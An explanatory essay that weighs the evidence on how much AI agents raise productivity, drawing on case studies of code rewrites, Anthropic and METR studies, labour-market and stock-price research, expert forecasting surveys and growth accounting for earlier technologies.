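Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising. GitHub did something similar with the software that runs its Copilot agent. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, the new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. The engineer who drove most of the work, backed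 by a team, put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

By that estimate, the GitHub rewrite was three to seven times as fast in calendar time. The saving in labour was probably larger. With a team of five people costing $200,000 a year each, the old way would have cost $1 million to $2 million. The new way cost $120,000 for AI, perhaps $60,000 for the engineer's time, and whatever the supporting team cost.

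Both cases prove that agents can complete projects of this size. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary projects, partly because a rewrite suits agents unusually well. The old program defines what the new one must do, so engineers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results, whereas most work has no finished version to compare against. Engineers need this check because Claude translated nearly 49,000 lines of Bun a day, and someone who read 500 lines an hour would need more than 1,000 hours to read the whole translation.

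People also tend to write about their successes. Suppose 1,000 teams try agents on a big project. The typical speed-up is a factor of 1.2, and about a third of teams differ from that by more than a factor of two. If the speed-ups follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, four teams in ten lose time, but the best team is about 11 times as fast. If only the best team publishes an article, readers will greatly overestimate the average speed-up. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had also bought Bun in December 2025, so Bun's report came from inside the company selling the tool.

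The time saved may also overstate the gain. If GitHub would never have spent a year of a team's time on the rewrite, the gain is only how much better the new version is than the old one, which already worked.

### Time saved in 100,000 conversations

Sampling avoids the problem of hand-picked successes. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) used 100,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took the user with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. Savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports. Most of these people used Claude as an assistant, so the study isn't direct evidence about agents.

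The researchers tested how well Claude could estimate the time needed for 1,000 software tasks with recorded working times. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is good enough to tell long tasks from short ones. But the developers in METR's first trial could do that too, and they still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

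Claude also has no information about what happens after the conversation ends. With an 80% time saving, a 1.4-hour task takes 17 minutes. If the user then spends half an hour checking and correcting the result, the total rises to 47 minutes and the speed-up falls from 5 times to 1.8 times.

To extrapolate to the whole US economy, Tamkin and McCrory weighted each task's saving by the wages employers pay for it. They counted no gain for tasks missing from their sample and assumed everyone would adopt the AI of 2025 within ten years. On these assumptions, AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, roughly doubling the recent rate. In their formula, this is equivalent to making 11% of paid work five times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged. Software developers contribute 19% of the gain, while restaurants and construction contribute little because few of their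 tasks appear in the data.

Anthropic presents the figure as an exercise and not a prediction, because AI will improve and adoption will be uneven. A January 2026 report in Anthropic's Economic Index series lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points a year by accounting for tasks that Claude fails at. Including time spent on checking would lower it further.

### Workers' estimates and records of their output

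Workers know what happened after the conversation, but they have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. This weakens METR's survey of 349 technical workers, who reported a bigger rise in speed than in value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and keen AI users were probably more likely to reply. METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the published work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in its trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

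Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected the figure to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. If people always exaggerate by about the same factor, this trend is more reliable than any single figure. But respondents gave all three answers in one sitting, and anyone who believes AI is improving quickly will report a rising trend.

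A survey by the software company Atlassian found the reverse. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers who thought AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. AI coding tools improved a great deal that year, so worse tools are an unlikely cause. Developers may have become harder to impress, or the two samples may have differed. Either way, forecasters shouldn't put much weight on the direction of change in a single survey, let alone its exact numbers.

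Computer records don't depend on memory. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's engineers as mostly directing and reviewing agents instead of typing code. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer produced eight times as many lines of code a day as before. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Microsoft's developers had submitted only 13–22% more pull requests a week with an older assistant. Agents probably help more than assistants, but much of the difference could come from counting lines instead of finished changes.

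When a team adopts an agent as its default tool, it also gets newer models, new colleagues and new habits in the same months. A simple comparison of its output before and after adoption therefore measures the combined effect of all these changes, not the agent's effect alone.

Records of use measure gain even less directly. In an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic states that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the agent. People clearly find it useful, but they would also spend more hours with an agent that needed more supervision. And faster coding may not bring software to customers any sooner. *Faster code is not the same as better software delivered sooner* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found companies mostly using AI to write code faster, without solving productivity problems in the rest of software development.

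### The pace of research at Anthropic

The gains from agents should appear early at AI companies, whose staff get the newest models first and know how to use them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of such a company. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public.

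METR mainly used a score that combines the results of many benchmarks, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It dated unreleased models from when most employees could use them, which put them on the same timeline as public ones. It then compared two rates:

acceleration = yearly rise in score since October 2025 / yearly rise in score from March 2024 to October 2025

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

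The acceleration is the recent rate of progress divided by the earlier rate, so it is too high if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow or its scores understated that progress. For example, if the normal rate was 25% faster than the one METR measured, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.5. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

Most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though they wouldn't be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They based this partly on other evidence that Anthropic redacted. The doubling seems plausible, partly because it surprised people who had expected much less. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup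 of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

AI's share of the current acceleration is harder to estimate, but METR subjectively puts it at about 80%. On a simple reading, this means that if progress doubled, it would have been 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

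Readers can't check the 80%. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Someone who trusts METR's judgment has good reason to believe that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but can't check how much AI contributes.

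Even the public evidence concerns benchmark scores, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of it involves tasks with clear answers.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up much higher, at about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its earlier review (METR, 2026) had criticised a staff survey at Anthropic for its small sample and its framing. But a 12-fold speed-up for researchers is consistent with a twofold one for the company, and Cotra works out how they could both be true. Cotra and others also use METR's findings to forecast much faster progress.

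Better models come from more training compute and from better algorithms. If only algorithmic progress sped up, it had to speed up by more than the total, perhaps two to three times. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

rate of algorithmic progress = constant × √(researchers' work × computing power)

With computing power unchanged, doubling the rate of research takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the figure for tripling to about ten because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up.

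The match with the staff's 12 depends on the assumed weights, so it is less impressive than it looks. If researchers' work counted for 70% instead of half, a speed-up of about 2.7 to 4.8 times would be enough. The basic point holds for any reasonable weights, though, because researchers still have to wait for an experiment's results even if setting it up takes an hour instead of a day.

### Stock prices and job advertisements

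Few companies let outsiders examine their data. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) instead infer from stock prices which companies are most exposed to agents, then follow those companies' job advertisements.

The analysis starts with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. In the analysis, a response counts as agentic if it ends with a request to use a software tool, for example to run code or read a file. Agentic responses made up 8.5% of OpenRouter's tokens in September 2025 and 76.8% a year later.

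For each company, they take 26 weeks of stock returns and fit

stock return = a + b × growth in agentic tokens + c × market return + error

In weeks when agent use grows quickly, companies with a high b ("agentic beta") tend to have higher stock returns than the market's overall return would predict. Investors seem to expect these companies to benefit from agents.

The researchers then matched 1,784 listed companies to 34.8 million US job postings. Companies with an agentic beta one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower over nine. Exposure to AI use in general predicted no significant change once the researchers accounted for agentic beta.

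A company's prospects could affect both its stock price and its hiring, so the researchers also studied the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025, measuring exposure just before it. Until then, posting growth had not differed significantly between companies with high and low exposure. Over the following six months, growth was 4.7% lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure. The drop was in junior and mid-level jobs, with no significant change for senior ones, and advertised wages didn't fall.

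The weakest part of this approach is the assumption that agentic beta measures exposure to agents. Companies with higher betas were somewhat more likely to mention AI agents in later official filings, by 1.4 percentage points on an average of 5.5%. But the average beta is highest among makers of durable consumer goods, such as cars and furniture, where most people wouldn't expect agents to do the most work.

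Each company's beta is also very noisy. If a stock moves by 5% in a typical week for company-specific reasons, an estimate of its response to a typical surge in agent use from 26 weeks of data has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. The average response in healthcare, the industry with the most negative exposure, is only half that size. Random noise usually hides a relationship rather than creating one, so the greater concern is that some other factor affected both these stocks and hiring.

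The timing gives some reason to doubt that agents caused the fall in job postings. Postings at exposed companies were already lower in October 2025, when the agentic share of tokens had risen only from 8.5% to 10.3%. By June 2026, monthly agentic tokens had grown about fiftyfold, but the estimated effect was slightly smaller over nine months (4.3%) than over six. Companies may have cut hiring in anticipation of agents, but an unrelated shock, such as the federal government shutdown that began on 1 October, could produce a similar pattern if it hit exposed companies harder.

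Even if agents caused the whole drop, the drop wouldn't show how much they helped. Companies advertise fewer jobs when their staff get more done, but also when managers merely expect them to. Because the study compares companies with each other, it can't show whether total hiring fell. Workers whom the exposed companies didn't hire may have found jobs elsewhere.

### Large gains on jobs and small national ones

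In November 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years and the same as the average since 1947. If agents are making some people several times as productive, the national figures don't yet show it.

Productivity growth of 2.1% neither proves nor rules out a gain from AI, because the figure includes everything that affects productivity and nobody knows what growth would have been without AI. If it would have been 1.5%, AI added 0.6 points. If it would have been 2.5%, AI lowered it. Another quarter of data won't settle the question, because quarterly figures are noisy and get revised.

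A simple multiplication shows how little a few spectacular cases add to the total:

share of national hours saved = share of hours in suitable tasks × share of those done with agents × time saved

About 3.5% of US jobs are in occupations related to mathematics and coding. In Tamkin and McCrory's data, programmers spend 38% of their time writing and rewriting code, so coding in these jobs makes up about 1.3% of all working hours. The other numbers in the table are guesses.

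| Where people use agents | Share of all hours | Share done with agents | Time saved | National hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding only | 1.3% | 50% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Some office work | 10% | 20% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Most office work | 30% | 50% | 50% | 7.5% |

In the first two rows, the total gain is well within the normal year-to-year variation in productivity growth. Even if perfect agents saved all the time in the first row, the national saving would be only 0.7%.

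Outside software, the use of agents may still be closer to the second row than the third. About 90% of firms in four rich countries reported that AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years, according to a working paper published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in February 2026. Executives who used AI did so for about an hour and a half a week. Much has changed since February, but few firms can have reorganised their work around agents in that time. Earlier inventions also took years to affect national productivity.

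Official statistics may also miss some of the gain. US statisticians value software that a company writes for its own use mainly by what it cost to produce. If an agent lets GitHub produce the same program for a tenth of the cost, this method can show a fall in investment instead of a rise in output per hour. The benefit would appear in the figures only later, if the engineers spent the saved time on something that customers pay for.

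The gain in the third row would be much easier to detect. If agents reached that level over five years, and people used the saved hours as productively as before, labour productivity would grow about 1.6 percentage points a year faster than otherwise. Normal growth is around 2%, so a few years of this would show clearly even in noisy data.

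## Asking experts and forecasters

National statistics cover only the past and can't yet show how much agents add to output, so forecasters also ask people what they expect. Respondents can draw on knowledge that no benchmark captures, but their answers also reflect their habits.

### Questions that someone can score

"Will agents make the economy much more productive?" is a poor survey question, because one person can say yes and mean growth of 3% a year while another means 30%. It is better to ask for average annual growth in US labour productivity from 2025 to 2029, and to name the official series that will determine the correct answer.

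Good surveys ask for probabilities as well as best guesses. Two economists might both give 2.5% growth as their best guess, but one sees a 10% chance of growth above 4% and the other a 10% chance of growth above 15%. Written reasons also help, because they show which respondents misread the question.

Conditional questions separate how capable AI will become from what effect it will have. Each person gives a probability for every scenario and a growth forecast within it. The overall forecast should then be roughly

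expected growth = sum over scenarios of (probability of the scenario × expected growth in it)

The drawback is that nobody can ever score a forecast for a scenario that doesn't happen.

The choice of panel matters as much as the wording of the questions. Economists know about growth and adoption, while AI researchers know the systems. Many surveys add superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics. None of these groups has a record of predicting what happens to an economy when machines can do most jobs, because that has never happened.

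### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues ran the most thorough survey of this kind between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid economists and AI experts $100 an hour, with prizes for the best written reasons. They checked answers for contradictions, such as scenario probabilities that didn't add up to 100%, and gave people a chance to fix them.

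The three scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Freelance software work | Other abilities | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI handles half of the jobs that take a person a day | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's; robots that unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | AI handles almost all jobs that take five days | Automated laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells; taxis that drive anywhere people can | 47.4% |
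| Rapid | AI outperforms every freelancer | Years of research done in months or days; robots that can help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

The next table gives median forecasts of annual US GDP growth, averaged over the five years before each date.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
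| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' overall forecast is high compared with those of governments, banks and other institutions. Of nine such forecasts for the same years, eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%. Small differences in growth also add up over time. A growth rate of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the US economy 25% larger by 2050.

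GDP growth also understates the productivity gain economists expect, because they think fewer people will work. In the rapid scenario, they expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. Labour productivity would then grow by 4.0% a year, about twice the recent rate.

Still, 3.5% is a modest figure for a world in which AI outperforms people at most tasks. Economists most often attributed it to slow and uneven adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. Others pointed to ageing, lower immigration and trade wars, or to the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. A few thought rapid progress could itself reduce growth by causing social unrest or leading many people to stop working.

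The economists' forecasts of AI use show how much the adoption argument matters. They estimated that AI would assist 8% of working hours in 2030 in the slow scenario and 24% in the rapid one. They also expected labour productivity to grow 1.2 percentage points a year faster in the rapid scenario, which adds up to about 6% over five years. To get 6% from an extra 16% of hours, AI has to save roughly a third of the time in each of those hours, which today's assistants can do on some tasks. So the economists seem to have pictured extremely capable systems that few people use and that save those people only a moderate amount of time.

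According to Karger and colleagues, people whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh the obstacles, and some doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant measure.

There are good reasons to treat the medians with caution. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted, about 3%, finished the survey, and the final sample included just two economists from the "well-known" group. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have pulled forecasts towards those rates. *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), by Bayesian Investor, the pseudonym of a superforecaster who took part, suggests that the AI company staff who see the largest effects may have been too busy to answer. Nobody can check that, but the AI experts in the sample were far more cautious than many industry leaders.

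Medians also hide unusual views. Bayesian Investor forecast growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. If nine people forecast 2.5% and one forecasts 32%, the median is 2.5% and the mean is about 5.5%. A forecaster who cares about the chance of an extreme outcome needs the whole distribution.

### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Published forecasts differ far more than the survey medians do. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates that run from an extra 0.07 percentage points a year to growth of around 30%. Cunningham, quoted by Karger and colleagues, argues that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters would mostly agree about growth if they agreed about what AI systems will be able to do.

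Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variation in economists' forecasts into four parts. For GDP growth in 2030 they found:

| Source of variation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
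| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from uncertainty. Some comes from disagreement, which is almost entirely about the effects of AI, the opposite of Cunningham's conclusion.

A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 20% or more, and another quarter gave it 6.7% or less. They expected growth to be only about one percentage point higher in that scenario than in the others, so a 13-point gap in probability changes the overall forecast by about 0.13 percentage points. Within the rapid scenario, however, the middle half of the growth forecasts ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 points.

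The result also depends on who answers. If everyone in a group believed that rapid progress would bring growth of 30%, the same gap in probability would separate their overall forecasts by almost four percentage points, and disagreement about the pace of AI would matter a great deal. So Karger and colleagues can be right about academic economists while Cunningham is right about the wider public argument, which includes people who expect explosive growth.

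The forecasts for 2050 are also harder to interpret because the scenarios only specify what AI can do in 2030. Two economists could both assume rapid progress until 2030, but one could expect it to stop then and the other could expect it to continue for twenty years. The calculation counts the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economic effects. Bayesian Investor expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s whether progress before 2030 was moderate or rapid, so the scenarios hardly affected that forecast for 2050.

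Karger and colleagues discuss a related worry, that respondents pictured different systems under the same label. They think this had little effect, since the respondents' written reasons suggest they understood the label in broadly similar ways. That is convincing for 2030, but for 2050 the survey can't really separate disagreement about what the label means from disagreement about what will happen.

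### A panel that answers every month

A single survey goes out of date quickly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys computer scientists, economists, industry and policy experts, superforecasters and the public every month for three years. Because the same people keep answering, researchers can see who changes their mind and, eventually, whose forecasts were right.

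The panel's forecasts of time horizons became outdated very quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey asked for the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

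On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for December and within half an hour of the other two forecasts.

Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original long-run estimate. The panel seems to have extrapolated sensibly from that trend, although the trend had ended. At the faster pace METR reported in November, one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would have reached about 7.5 hours by the end of the year.

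In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was only five of 15 problems, so a little luck could change the score a lot. But even three correct answers, or 20%, would have beaten the forecast for 2026.

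The panel now expects AI to be somewhat more important than it did before. In both summer 2025 and spring 2026, it rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small, given that AI repeatedly exceeded the panel's expectations during those nine months.

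Economic forecasts changed even less. In February 2026, the panel thought rapid progress was more likely than the participants in Karger and colleagues' survey had, but its economic forecasts were about the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that when the panel considered rapid progress again that summer, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow 5% a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Karger and colleagues' AI experts gave a similar figure, 5.3%, for the US.

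### Will anyone build planning systems?

Most surveys cover AI in general. One exception is a survey of superforecasters about systems that plan, which used the premises of Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. The first premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems that outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand their own position in the world. The second is that people will have strong incentives to build them.

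Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reports that the superforecasters gave an 80% chance that AI systems that plan and act will be feasible to build, and a 90% chance that they will be attractive to build if feasible. Carlsmith had given 65% and 80%. Multiplying each pair gives a 72% chance of both, compared with Carlsmith's 52%. The superforecasters were much less worried than Carlsmith about what would happen next, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route at 1% instead of 5%.

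Participants first answered alone, then discussed their answers on a shared platform, and updated them in a final round in May 2023. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, half their figure for planning systems. The definitions differ, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but Carlsmith wonders whether the difference is large enough to explain the gap.

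The survey also illustrates a known problem with splitting a forecast into steps. Multiplying the superforecasters' median answers for all six premises gives about 0.2%, a fifth of their direct estimate. People may forget that each step assumes the earlier ones have happened, or avoid probabilities near 100%, and these errors compound over six steps. A forecast of practical gains that multiplies capability, reliability, adoption and time saved could be too low for the same reasons.

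The two answers relevant to practical gains are now mostly of historical interest, because companies sell agents that plan over many steps and plainly have strong incentives to improve them. Neither premise is about how much useful work the systems will do.

### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasters predicted AI benchmark results for 2025 fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the predictions that 421 people had made for the end of that year.

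| What they forecast | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% during the survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
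| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half and expected far more public concern than there was. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct one would still have led to a forecast of about $19 billion. They were also unusually confident about AI, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their good record on benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a typical expert would have done as well.

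*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

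The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Three of Todd's own five formal forecasts fell within Todd's stated range, and the other two also greatly underestimated progress. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

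The forecasters' errors were all in the same direction, but they aren't independent, because nearly all of them depend on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. If it had stopped, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic on many questions at once. The record shows that people misjudged one important trend, which is weaker evidence of a permanent bias than a dozen separate mistakes would be.

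Todd sees two mistakes behind the personal forecasts that were too low. One was to split the difference between the faster trend and the older, slower one when it was unclear which would continue. The other was to misread how benchmark scores grow. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny but takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecast of another two points the next year will be far too low.

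Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* examines economists' long-run productivity forecasts using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked for ten-year US forecasts since the early 1990s.

| When they made the forecast | Forecast for the next ten years | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1998 | 1.5% a year | 2.1–2.7% |
| 2004 | 2.5% | about 1.3% |
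| 2023 | 1.3% | not yet known |
| Early 2026 | 1.8% | not yet known |

Forecasters missed the internet boom, and by the time they raised their forecasts it was ending. Bad data partly explain why they missed it. In early 1997, a forecast of 1.5% productivity growth was optimistic compared with the official figures, which showed growth of just 0.7% over the previous ten years and a first estimate of 0.8% for 1996. Statisticians later revised the 1996 figure to 2.7%, partly because they had begun to count software as investment.

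Kishor's evidence shows that economists' productivity forecasts have erred in both directions. They were about one percentage point too low in the 1990s and about one point too high in 2004. Both times, the economists had assumed that the next decade would be much like the last. That method fails whenever the trend changes, so if agents cause a surge in productivity, these forecasters will probably notice it late.

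### Whether growth forecasts are too low as well

People who underestimated what AI could do may also have underestimated its effect on the economy. The simplest version of this argument changes the probabilities of the scenarios. Using the economists' median growth forecasts of 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, the expected growth rate for 2030 is

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5%

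The slow scenario now looks much less likely than 39%. In that scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. By November 2026, METR had found that public models could do half of its tasks that take a person 27 hours. Freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks, though, and the scenarios also cover robots, which may be slower to improve. Even if the probabilities were 10% for the slow scenario, 50% for the middle one and 40% for the rapid one, expected growth would rise to only 2.8%. If rapid progress were certain, it would rise to only 3.3%.

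So better forecasts of capability would barely change the economists' growth forecasts. Those forecasts can be far too low only if the economists are wrong about what happens once capable AI exists. Bayesian Investor thinks they are wrong, and expects many of the survey's forecasts to prove about ten times too cautious. Bayesian Investor argues that slow adoption is characteristic of companies run by people. If AI systems can start and staff new companies, those companies don't have to wait for old ones to reorganise, and the supply of labour stops limiting growth.

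However, the economists have been right on this point so far. Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would not have a large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. AI companies' revenue exceeded the forecasts, which suggests that people find the systems useful. But $100 billion is only about 0.3% of an economy the size of the US, so revenue could be double what people expected without changing the growth rate much.

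This success is weak evidence about 2030, since someone who expected explosive growth in the 2030s would also have predicted ordinary growth in 2026. The misses on capability are a good reason to raise growth forecasts by a few tenths of a percentage point. Forecasting growth of 10% or 30% requires a separate argument that capable AI would spread much faster than earlier technologies did.

Adoption data may test that argument before GDP data does. The economists expect AI to assist 10% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. According to Todd, most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. If the two measures are comparable and use keeps growing at the pace these figures imply, it will pass 10% in 2027.

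## Comparison with earlier technologies

In a survey by Karger and colleagues, economists often justified modest growth forecasts by citing electricity, cars and personal computers. A forecaster can make such comparisons more carefully by starting with the numbers from past cases before asking how agents differ.

### Reference-class forecasting

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky noticed that people planning a project think through its steps and ignore how similar projects turned out. Kahneman had made the same mistake on a team writing a school textbook. The team's members guessed that they would need about two more years, but they took eight. One of them had made that guess and then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years.

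Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned this lesson into a procedure. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) contrasts the "outside view", based on the results of past projects, with the planners' "inside view". Its example is the cost of large transport projects, where forecasts go wrong because planners are optimistic or deliberately misrepresent the costs.

The Association for Project Management lists three steps in *How can project managers reduce risk in an uncertain world*: choose a class of similar finished projects, work out the distribution of their results, and use it to find the likely result of the new project. Suppose engineers estimate that a tram line will cost $1 billion. Suppose also that half of all past tram lines went at least 40% over budget, and a fifth went at least 60% over. A city that accepts an even chance of overspending should set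 aside $1.4 billion, and one that accepts a one-in-five chance should set aside $1.6 billion. The city can then adjust for real differences, such as an existing tunnel, but it should do so cautiously because most planners think their own project is special.

The method works less well for technologies. A planner can find budgets and final costs for dozens of tram lines, but economic historians have good productivity figures for only about three technologies as broad as AI, which is too few to give much of a distribution.

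### Steam, electricity and computers

Economic historians estimate the effect of a technology with growth accounting:

contribution to productivity growth = (share of national income earned by the machines × growth in machines per worker) + gains from making or running the machines more efficiently

In Britain between 1850 and 1870, steam power per worker grew by 5.2% a year, but stationary steam engines earned only 1.2% of national income. The first part of the formula gives 0.012 × 5.2 = 0.06 percentage points a year. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) adds another 0.06 for cheaper steam power and 0.26 for railways, for a total of 0.38. Even a technology that spreads fast adds little at first, because it starts as a small part of the economy.

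Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, bring together later estimates for three technologies. Computing here includes software and telecommunications.

| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to productivity growth each year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam (UK) | 1760–1830 | 0.01 |
| | 1830–1870 | 0.30 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Electricity (US) | 1899–1919 | 0.10 |
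| | 1919–1929 | 0.14 to 0.37 |
| | 1929–1941 | 0.20 |
| Computing (US) | 1974–1995 | 0.77 |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 |

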